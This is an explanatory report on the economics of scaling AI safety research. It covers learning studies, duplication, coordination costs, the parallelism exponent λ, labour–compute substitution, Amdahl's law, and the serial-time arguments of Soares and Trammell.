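Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who asked the AI for explanations kept their advantage, while the gains faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so that last comparison may partly reflect differences between the students.

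Results for programming are less encouraging. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI averaged 89% on a coding assessment and those without it 69%, but immediately afterwards only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, against 85% of the others. The AI group had spent about half as long on the hardest task, so they may have remembered less because they practised less. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it.

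*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users who seemed to be replacing practice with AI, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the way people used AI caused the difference. Together, these studies suggest that AI speeds up learning when people use it as a tutor and slows it when it does the exercises for them. The experiments lasted hours or weeks, and the one by Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now. None of them measured how quickly people acquire research taste.

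AI may also change how much a junior researcher needs to know to be worth hiring. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed found senior engineers far better at using AI coding agents, because juniors often accept badly designed code without noticing. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can judge research directions and direct AI systems. In the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI methods led their first project 1.4 years sooner, but also that teams using AI averaged 2.0 junior members instead of 2.9. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, and most of the data predate large language models. Still, AI could shorten training while reducing the number of training places.

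The burden of knowledge is different for automated researchers, because developers can train a model once and then run many copies, none of which has to be trained again. Jones points out in the 2026 talk that AI systems are trained on a far wider range of material than any person has read, and can therefore combine ideas from distant fields. Jones adds that their mistakes are hardest to catch when they fall outside the user's expertise. A safety team that relies on such systems needs less human training to produce results, but it still needs people who have learned enough to check those results.

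## Overlapping work: what a larger workforce adds at one moment

When many researchers work at once, each adds less, even if all are fully trained. They repeat one another's work and spend time keeping one another informed, and later recruits may suit the work less well than earlier ones. This pushes λ, the exponent for the effect of extra people at one moment, below 1. Researchers mostly choose values of λ between 0.4 and 0.75, based on very little evidence.

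### Duplicated results

Duplication depends on how crowded a field is. Suppose a field has 1,000 questions that each take a researcher one year, and each researcher independently picks one at random. In a year, 100 researchers would answer about 95 different questions and 200 would answer 181, so doubling the staff would nearly double the results. But going from 600 researchers to 1,200 would raise the number of questions answered from 451 to 699, a speed-up of only 1.55, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.63. Doubling again to 2,400 would be equivalent to a λ of 0.38.

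Real researchers talk to each other, so they avoid some of this duplication. But they also read the same papers and follow the same fashions, which causes more duplication than random choice would. When companies keep their results confidential, outsiders have to rediscover them. Some repetition is useful because a second team may find a mistake the first one missed, but it still adds less than a new result.

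*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes λ to duplication alone. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes it more broadly, as a sign that research effort is hard to do in parallel. Two people can therefore quote different values of λ even if they agree about how research works.

### Communication and integration

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from ten people to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190, and roughly doubles the number of working relationships each person has to maintain.

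Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds this cost into a model of teams whose members use AI agents. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with β, the time a team needs is:

T = W/n + (a + bτ) · n

A larger team finishes the work itself sooner but spends longer on coordination. The total time is lowest when the team size, n, is √(W/(a + bτ)). Here W is the amount of human work in the task, which the team shares equally. The effort of keeping everyone's intentions consistent is a, and the effort of fitting their output together is b. τ (tau) is how many times as much each person produces with AI agents as without them.

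In Liang's example without AI, W is 5,000, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so the best team size is 100. The formula gives these times for smaller and larger teams:

| Team size | Time on the work itself | Time on coordination | Total time | λ implied by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 12.5 | 212.5 | – |
| 50 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 25 | 100 | 125 | −0.32 |

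A team of 200 takes as long as a team of 50. Returns are negative beyond 100 people.

Liang also calculates that the best team size falls from 100 to 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten, because there is less human work to share out and each person has far more of their colleagues' output to integrate. Liang concludes that organisations using AI should move towards smaller, more autonomous teams.

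Much of that fall comes from keeping the task the same size while the agents take over nine tenths of the human work. If the task were ten times as large, the best team size would be 58. Liang chose the parameters for illustration rather than measuring them in real teams, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### Splitting a field into separate teams

A research field can avoid much of the coordination overhead behind Brooks's law because most of its members do not need to work together. If 600 safety researchers all had to coordinate with each other, they would maintain 179,700 links. Sixty teams of ten would have 2,700 links inside the teams and 1,770 between the team leaders, for a total of 4,470, or about 2.5% as many. Adding another 60 teams would not create any new links within the existing teams.

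AI safety already works somewhat like this, with its technical staff spread over dozens of organisations, so Brooks's law is a stronger argument against doubling the staff of one project than against doubling the field.

Teams can work in parallel only on problems that can be solved separately. One team can test models for deception while another studies their internal workings, but people designing parts of a single training method have to make those parts fit together. Teams that communicate less are also more likely to duplicate each other's work. Publishing helps because one paper can inform any number of readers, although a field twice the size also produces about twice as many papers to read. A funder can reduce both the need for coordination and the duplication by starting new teams on neglected problems rather than enlarging existing teams.

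### Less suitable recruits

The next person to join a field may be less productive than the average person already in it. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates of falling researcher ability are one sign of this. Erdil and colleagues warn that, because of such differences, doubling research spending does not necessarily double the effective amount of research.

Suppose λ would be 0.75 if all researchers were equally able, but a field of 600 hires 600 people who are each 80% as productive as the present staff. The field then has the equivalent of 1,080 researchers, and its rate of progress rises by 55% instead of the 68% it would have gained from equally productive hires. Someone who estimated λ from headcount, without adjusting for productivity, would get 0.64.

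The loss may be smaller than this in AI safety, because training programmes are so selective that some applicants they reject may be nearly as good as those they accept. It may be larger for senior roles, where suitable people are scarce.

Tadepalli points out a related weakness in the standard formula, which assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. Some problems need a level of ability that extra people cannot supply, and for those, λ is of little use for estimating the value of hiring.

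Copies of one AI model are all equally able, so this reason for a low λ does not apply to them. But they may have more similar ideas than different people would, and so duplicate more of each other's work.

### The values people use

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a value of 0.75 for λ. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in their model of automated AI research, and say in a footnote that they are "not aware of good evidence" about λ. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a median estimate of about 0.55 for changes close to likely staffing levels, and considers 0.4 plausible there too.

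In an online discussion, a participant who preferred a median of 0.4 told Greenblatt that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2, the lowest in this debate. This is a second-hand report of an opinion, so it deserves little weight. In a published paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) set the exponent for research labour at 0.4 to illustrate a growth model, in line with their survey of earlier estimates.

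The choice of λ makes a large difference to what extra staff achieve:

| λ | Speed-up from twice the staff | Speed-up from ten times the staff | Time saved on a fixed problem by doubling | 1,000 researchers equal one working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 41% | 178 times faster |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 34% | 63 times faster |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 32% | 45 times faster |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 24% | 16 times faster |
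| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 13% | 4 times faster |

For a problem that would take the present field ten years, doubling the staff saves about four years at the top of this range and just over one at the bottom.

### Greenblatt's test

The last column of the table shows a test that Greenblatt applied to the low values of λ. If λ were 0.4 at every scale, 1,000 OpenAI researchers of average skill would make progress no faster than one such researcher working at 16 times normal speed, because 1,000^0.4 is about 16. Greenblatt found this very hard to believe, and found a λ of 0.2 even harder to believe, since the 1,000 researchers would then only match one working at four times normal speed.

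The same λ of 0.4 looks more reasonable over a smaller range. It implies that 1,000 researchers make as much progress as 100 working 2.5 times faster, which Greenblatt thought sensible. Greenblatt concluded that 0.4 could be right near current staffing levels but is probably too low for the whole range down to a single person.

The examples of duplication and team size support this conclusion, since λ starts near 1 in both and falls as the group grows. If λ were 1 for the first 100 researchers and 0.4 after that, 1,000 researchers would equal one person working about 250 times faster, and the strange result would disappear. But part of its strangeness is unrelated to λ, because one person, however fast, lacks the range of expertise of 1,000 specialists, and the formula does not measure this.

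A λ estimated for a large AI company may therefore be too low for AI safety, which has fewer people spread over many topics. A crowded topic within the field could still have a low λ.

Greenblatt eventually suspected that the two sides were using λ for different things. Greenblatt meant only the loss from dividing work among more people, whereas the lower estimates may also have reflected shortages of computing power.

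### Computing power as a second input

Much AI research consists of experiments that need computing power, usually called compute. If a team doubles and its compute stays the same, each person can run only half as many experiments. This is why Davidson and Houlden give labour an exponent α below 1. In full, their formula is:

rate of progress ∝ (N^α · C^(1−α))^λ

C is the compute available for experiments. They set α, labour's share of the research input, to 0.5. The exponent on labour alone is then λ × α, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and they treat anything from 0.15 to 0.6 as possible. At 0.3, doubling the staff makes progress 23% faster, and ten times the staff makes it twice as fast. If compute grows in proportion to staff, the exponent is 0.6, and doubling both makes progress 52% faster.

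One way to estimate α is to look at how research organisations divide their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation that gets the most research for its money will spend on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would make labour's share 41% of the two combined.

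Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give a much higher estimate of labour's share, about 80% in research and development organisations, based on US industry statistics. With this value, they can explain why AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten years while computing resources have doubled every two. But their figure covers research organisations of every kind, and AI research uses more equipment than most. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 deep learning models and estimated that research using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research overall.

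| Labour's share (α) | Exponent on labour if λ is 0.6 | Speed-up from twice the staff, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.39 |

If labour's share is a third, a λ of 0.6 gives the same result as a λ of 0.2 with no allowance for compute. The low figure attributed to Besiroglu could be compatible with the higher ones from Davidson, Houlden and Greenblatt if it already accounts for limited compute.

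Researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters slightly less than Davidson and Houlden assume. They report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI development, expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22. Davidson and Houlden's median values give 0.3, which implies that the same cut would slow progress by half.

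These figures describe research to make AI more capable. Safety work that consists mainly of argument needs hardly any compute, so its α is close to 1, while a team training large experimental models may have a low α. An AI company that doubles such a team without giving it more compute should expect much less than twice the output.

### More researchers or faster ones

Doubling a researcher's speed contributes more than adding a second researcher, because one person doesn't duplicate their own work and has no extra colleague to keep informed. However, the faster researcher has no more compute than before.

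Davidson and Houlden calculate both effects for a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The thirtyfold increase in numbers speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. The thirtyfold increase in speed avoids the penalty from λ and speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two increases provide 900 times as much thinking and make progress about 15 times as fast. The company would need about 290 times as many researchers to match the effect of the higher speed through numbers alone.

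The same rule applies to smaller gains in human researchers' speed. Better software or less administration might make everyone in a field of 600 work 20% faster. With a λ of 0.6, the field would need 36% more staff, or over 200 recruits, to get the same effect. Those recruits would also need training and supervision. Faster work has less of an advantage over hiring when researchers spend much of their time waiting for an experiment to finish, since working faster does not shorten the experiment.

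### Whether labour can replace compute

Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure that degree with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 1 in the formula. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits progress however many researchers there are. At 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless compute grows too.

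Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of labour relative to compute with how much compute companies bought per employee. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, labour and compute are probably substitutes.

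Their two models gave opposite results. The first measures compute directly and yields a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and yields a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make labour and compute almost perfect complements.

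The difference arises because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that frontier experiments still became more expensive. Companies nevertheless shifted their spending towards compute. This looks like substituting compute for labour if they need compute in general, but like dependence on a scarce input if they need frontier experiments.

These estimates matter much more for a large expansion than for a small one. The following speed-ups assume a λ of 0.6, a labour share that starts at 0.5, and no extra compute:

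| σ | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.26 | 2.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The value of σ hardly affects the result of doubling the staff unless it is close to 0. With ten times the staff, the speed-up could be anywhere from none to a factor of 2.5, depending on σ. The dispute over σ therefore matters mainly for predicting the effect of a vast number of AI researchers, and a funder deciding whether to double a field can largely ignore it.

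There are reasons to distrust both estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, with only 10% of research and development compute going to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how uncertain the data are.

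The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute. Fast-growing companies may not do this, either because they can't absorb new employees quickly enough or because they buy compute early, expecting to need it later. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Why λ is hard to measure

λ is hard to separate from β because the workforce and knowledge usually grow together. From 1948 to 2014, according to Erdil and colleagues, US research inputs grew by about 5.15% a year and total factor productivity by 1.41%. When growth is steady, λ times the first rate equals β times the second. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits these averages, but so does 0.6 with 2.2, or 0.2 with 0.7. Only the ratio λ/β can be worked out from them.

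There is too little year-to-year variation to separate the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research inputs and productivity in the data that Bloom and colleagues used. A correlation of ρ reduces the effective sample size to 1 − ρ² times the actual sample size, so the 67 years of data provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

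When they fitted the model anyway, λ came out at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, so it includes every value in the debate, as well as negative values, which would implausibly mean that more research slows progress. They could not rule out a λ of zero, and concluded that these data provide only weak evidence that the measured research inputs affected productivity at all. The belief that more researchers produce more progress therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as direct experience of how research works.

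The same problem led Davidson and Houlden to build their simulations around the ratio λα/β, for which they had evidence, instead of choosing β separately. When a simulation draws a higher exponent for labour, β rises with it to keep the ratio consistent with the past. This works well for predicting whether progress will speed up or slow down over many years, but it helps a funder much less, because working out what a one-off doubling saves requires λ itself.

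Better evidence would have to come from staffing changes unrelated to the state of knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies assign teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

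The answers would be evidence about both λ and σ. Suppose managers expected 20% more progress from doubling the researchers and 25% more from doubling the compute. If σ is 1, doubling both should give 50% more progress (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5), which implies a λ of 0.58. If managers expected more than 50% from doubling both, that would suggest that labour and compute are complements, while a lower figure would suggest that they are substitutes. These answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who divide budgets between staff and compute. AI safety organisations could ask their own research leads the same questions before deciding how many people to hire.

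## Serial time: steps that cannot start until others finish

Serial time sets a minimum duration for a project, and hiring more people cannot reduce it. For example, nobody can analyse an experiment's results before it has run, however many analysts are available.

### The critical path

Project planners find this minimum by listing every step, how long it takes and which other steps it has to wait for. The chain of dependent steps that takes the most time is called the critical path. The project will take at least that long, even if every step has all the staff it can use.

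Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a new training method stops a model from deceiving its users. The team needs three months to design the method and another four to train models with it. Meanwhile, colleagues spend five months building the tests. Running the tests takes two months, and an independent check of the results takes three more. The chain of steps through training takes 12 months and the chain through test-building takes 10, so the critical path is 12 months long.

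Extra people on test-building would save no time, because the tests are already finished two months before anyone can use them. Cutting the training from four months to two would save two months. Both chains would then last ten months, and faster training would save no more time unless test-building also sped up. The value of an extra person therefore depends on which step they join, which a total headcount does not show.

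Some steps are serial because each uses the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to define "inherently serial" problems, which nobody can efficiently split into parts that run at the same time. Its examples include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequences of decisions. The paper is about computation in machine learning and does not measure how much of a research project is serial. A faster computer or a faster thinker can still finish serial steps sooner, because only their order is fixed.

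People can sometimes start a step early by guessing the result it depends on. If an experiment has four possible results, four teams can each begin the follow-up to a different one, and three of them will later discard their work. Covering every combination of results takes 16 teams for two successive experiments and about a million for ten. A larger workforce can therefore save some serial time, but the number of teams needed grows exponentially with the number of experiments. The method also fails when nobody can list the possible results in advance, which is common in research on poorly understood problems.

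### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits how much it can gain from extra processors. The same reasoning applies to staff. Let s be the share of a project's present duration taken up by serial steps. The remaining share, 1 − s, shrinks in proportion as staff are added. If the present staff need time T, then n times as many people need:

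Tₙ = T · (s + (1 − s)/n)

Dividing T by Tₙ gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the term (1 − s)/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If a fifth of the work is serial, ten times the staff makes the project 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Unlimited staff makes it five times as fast. For a project that now takes ten years, the results are:

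| Staff | Years needed | Speed-up with a fifth serial | Speed-up if λ is 0.75 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 2.1 | 4.8 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | no limit |

When staff doubles, a project in which a fifth of the work is serial speeds up by almost the same amount as one with a λ of 0.75. Some of the loss attributed to duplication may therefore come from waiting for earlier steps to finish. The two speedups diverge only in large expansions. Under Amdahl's law, the λ for a small increase in staff equals the share of the project's current duration spent on divisible work. That share falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.29 once the staff has grown tenfold, because most of the project's duration is then serial.

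Even a tiny serial share matters when the workforce is very large. Vivek Kale's textbook *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a program that is 99% divisible, which runs only about 50 times as fast on 100 processors as on one.

The share s refers to calendar time, not effort. If everyone else has to wait while one person spends two years on a step, that step takes up a fifth of a ten-year project, even though it may use a negligible part of the field's researcher-years. Someone who looked only at budgets or staff lists would probably miss the step.

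Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, contrast this with "fixed-time" speed-up, in which the job grows with the number of processors. If a fifth of the time is serial, a field with ten times the staff could do 8.2 times as much work in the original ten years (0.2 + 0.8 × 10). This figure applies to a safety organisation that wants to test as many AI models as possible, while one that needs a single question answered by a certain date gets the 3.6-fold speed-up.

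### Jones's model of research bottlenecks

Amdahl's law divides work into steps that extra resources speed up and steps that they don't. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) offers a richer model, in which research consists of many tasks and a shortage in one only partly holds back the rest. People can do any of the tasks, and machines, which include AI, microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment, can do some of them.

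If r is the output of a task, the model combines the tasks like this:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks instead of between labour and compute. (Jones writes the exponent (σ−1)/σ as a single parameter, θ.) The model assumes that σ is below 1, so the weakest tasks pull the average down. At a σ of 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which Jones points out is also how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a system's parts. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one of them becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

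The model sets a limit on what even perfect machines can achieve. Suppose machines account for a share m of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of:

(1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones takes m to be a third, because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in official statistics. With a σ of 0.5, infinitely good machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and equipment such as microscopes does not improve, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

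Amdahl's law gives a lower limit for the same case. Removing a third of the time makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Jones gets a higher figure because the laboratory can then move its machine budget to the human tasks, which gives them 1.5 times as much money and multiplies the rate by 1.5 again. This second gain occurs only if extra money speeds up the remaining tasks. Money would help if the bottleneck were a shortage of skilled staff, but not if the laboratory were waiting for one result before choosing the next experiment.

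The limits rise when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The following table assumes infinitely productive machines and a σ of 0.5:

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Limit if money can speed up the remaining tasks | Limit if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

On these assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of all human research tasks before progress could become ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI was. Tadepalli derives a limit of the same form for AI research with unlimited computing power. If people must still do a share h of the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the same people could do without AI. If h is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. If σ is 0, the limit falls to ten times, because the formula becomes 1/h, which is Amdahl's 1/s with h in place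 of s.

The result therefore depends on σ, and the best evidence on it is indirect. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median σ of about 0.5. But that work compared research teams with different members, and a weak colleague may hold back a project more or less than a slow machine does.

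Jones also suggests an informal test, looking at what happened when one research task became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. Naam (2026) gives a more recent example in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This looks like a bottleneck, although some of the tokens may have gone into making each experiment better or into other work.

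Bottlenecks of this kind weaken as AI learns to do more of the tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that these bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. But an automated task may still have to wait for an earlier one to finish.

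### Soares's serial-time model

The best-known argument that serial time limits AI safety comes from Nate Soares, who in 2022 led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, or how to make AI act as intended. Soares was responding to researchers who justified work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it helped alignment even more. A simple model shows why Soares thought this was often a bad trade.

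In the model, aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into 180 pieces that each take one person five years. The other 100 split into four pieces that each take 25 years, and adding people cannot shorten them. All the pieces can proceed at the same time, so the critical path is 25 years.

Forty people are enough to reach that minimum. Four of them work on the long pieces for the full 25 years. The other 36 each complete five short pieces in that time, and 36 × 5 is 180. Everyone is busy throughout, and everything finishes together. Other headcounts give these results, provided the long pieces start first:

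| Headcount | Years until the short pieces are done | Years until the whole problem is solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 15 | 25 |
| 184 | 5 | 25 |
| 600 | 5 | 25 |

Doubling the staff halves the time, as if λ were 1, until there are 40 people. Hiring more than 40 doesn't bring the finishing date any closer. A field that hired 184 people would complete 900 of the 1,000 researcher-years in the first five years, so it would appear to be 90% finished when it still had 20 years to go.

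Suppose that dangerous AI is 26 years away. Forty people would finish with a year to spare. If some of their research brings dangerous AI two years closer, they have only 24 years and fail, even if that research completes all 180 short pieces at once. Without the long pieces, two recruits would make up for the lost time, because 42 people working for 24 years supply 1,008 researcher-years.

Soares uses the same reasoning to argue against relying on the surge of researchers and money that some people expect once dangerous AI is visibly close. If 10,000 people then worked for five years, they would supply 50,000 researcher-years, or 50 times the total in the model, but each long piece would still need another 20 years.

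The number 40 depends on nobody wasting any effort. Soares adds that, more realistically, the short pieces might take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them would be doing the work correctly, and only half of the time. That is 18,000 researcher-years for 900 useful ones. Spreading the work over 25 years would take 720 people, more than the roughly 600 technical staff in McAleese's count. So someone who accepts the model and its 25-year minimum could still think the field is too small.

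The two lost years would also cause failure only if AI arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it arrived later, the field could still succeed, and if it arrived sooner, the field would fail either way. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between five and 45 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is then 50%, and losing two years reduces it to 45%. Five percentage points would be a very large loss if human survival were at stake, but researchers could reasonably weigh it against a large enough gain elsewhere.

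### Is the hard part of alignment serial?

Soares assumes that the hardest part of alignment is conceptual. In this view, researchers still lack the right ideas for describing how minds pursue goals, and they need those ideas before they can reliably direct an AI system more capable than they are. Soares accepts that other work can be done in parallel. Many people can observe current models' behavior at once, and a large enough group studying an artificial mind might come to understand it fairly well.

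Critics reply that alignment may not require a complete theory. Practical methods might be good enough for AI systems of roughly human ability, and those systems could then help align their successors. The field would have to keep its methods ahead of AI's capabilities at every stage, but it would not have to finish a 25-year theoretical programme first. They also doubt that people can reason their way to the right concepts without regular feedback from experiments. If people can't, extra years of theoretical work may be worth less than Soares thinks.

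The line between theory and experiment is also less clear than the one between Soares's long and short pieces. Experimental work can have its own long chains of dependent steps. Interpretability, for example, is mostly experimental, but researchers had to find workable ways of examining one kind of network before they could build on those methods.

Soares compares the missing ideas to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Soares thinks both required somebody to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields may even need a new generation of researchers, trained in a half-right framework but young enough to replace it. Soares argues that if alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough however many people join, and even 25 years would be fast.

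These examples all come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and in each, one person's long effort succeeded. Engineering has often moved much faster when governments added people and money, most obviously in wartime. Soares's supporters answer that this worked because the engineers already knew what they were trying to build, whereas alignment researchers are still working that out.

General relativity took Einstein about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, with mathematical help from Marcel Grossmann. Three efforts of that length would take 24 years, which is close to the figure in the model. But nobody has shown that alignment needs three such efforts, or that they could not overlap.

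The argument also requires that this sort of work be indivisible. Even if one person has to do the central thinking, colleagues can shorten a 25-year piece of work by taking over that person's other duties, checking their reasoning and running their calculations. Several people can also attempt the same piece independently, although Soares has argued elsewhere that researchers with different visions of a solution seldom combine their efforts.

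A recent result in mathematics seems to count against the claim that deep problems cannot be divided up. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit a large swarm of AI agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. But the work may still have involved a long chain of dependent steps, which the agents got through sooner because they think quickly. Naam believes that running more agents mainly helps to solve many problems faster and does much less to help solve harder ones.

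Faster thinking could shorten the 25-year minimum itself. If a 25-year piece of work consists entirely of thinking, an AI system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could finish it in ten months. Running more copies of the system would not reduce that time.

Soares chose the figure of 25 years to illustrate the argument and did not estimate it from evidence. Changing it considerably alters the value of extra staff. If the 100 difficult researcher-years formed ten pieces of ten years each, the minimum would be ten years and the field could use 100 people. If they split into five-year pieces like the rest, 200 people could finish everything in five years. In each case, the largest useful headcount is the total work divided by the length of the longest piece. The model shows that a serial minimum can exist, but it provides no evidence that the field has reached one.

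### Trammell's ceiling on usable effort

Soares's minimum is a fixed property of the problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, instead proposes a limit that changes with the tools researchers have. He sets out the full theory in a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

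The argument starts from the premise that research, unlike production, cannot be scaled up by copying. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can produce at least twice as much, because it can build a second copy of its factory. A second research team that simply copies the first only repeats its discovery, and the repeat is nearly worthless. Extra research effort therefore helps only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time and combine the results.

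Trammell illustrates the limit with engineers trying to help a factory make robots more cheaply or quickly. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many improvements at once, so better tools could raise the number of engineers the factory can use.

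Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". They include anything that helps to divide, carry out, coordinate or combine research, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. If P is the largest amount of effort that the present tools can put to use, the idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A = θ · min(N, P)^λ · A^(−β)

Here min(N, P) is the smaller of N and P. Extra researchers speed up progress as before until N reaches the ceiling, P, after which they add nothing unless P rises.

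A low λ, by contrast, reduces the gain from every doubling but never to zero. The next table shows the rate of progress for a field that starts with 600 people. One column assumes a λ of 0.4 and no ceiling, and the other assumes a λ of 0.75 and a ceiling of 1,200 people.

| Headcount | λ of 0.4, no ceiling | λ of 0.75, ceiling at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,400 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
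| 6,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 60,000 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

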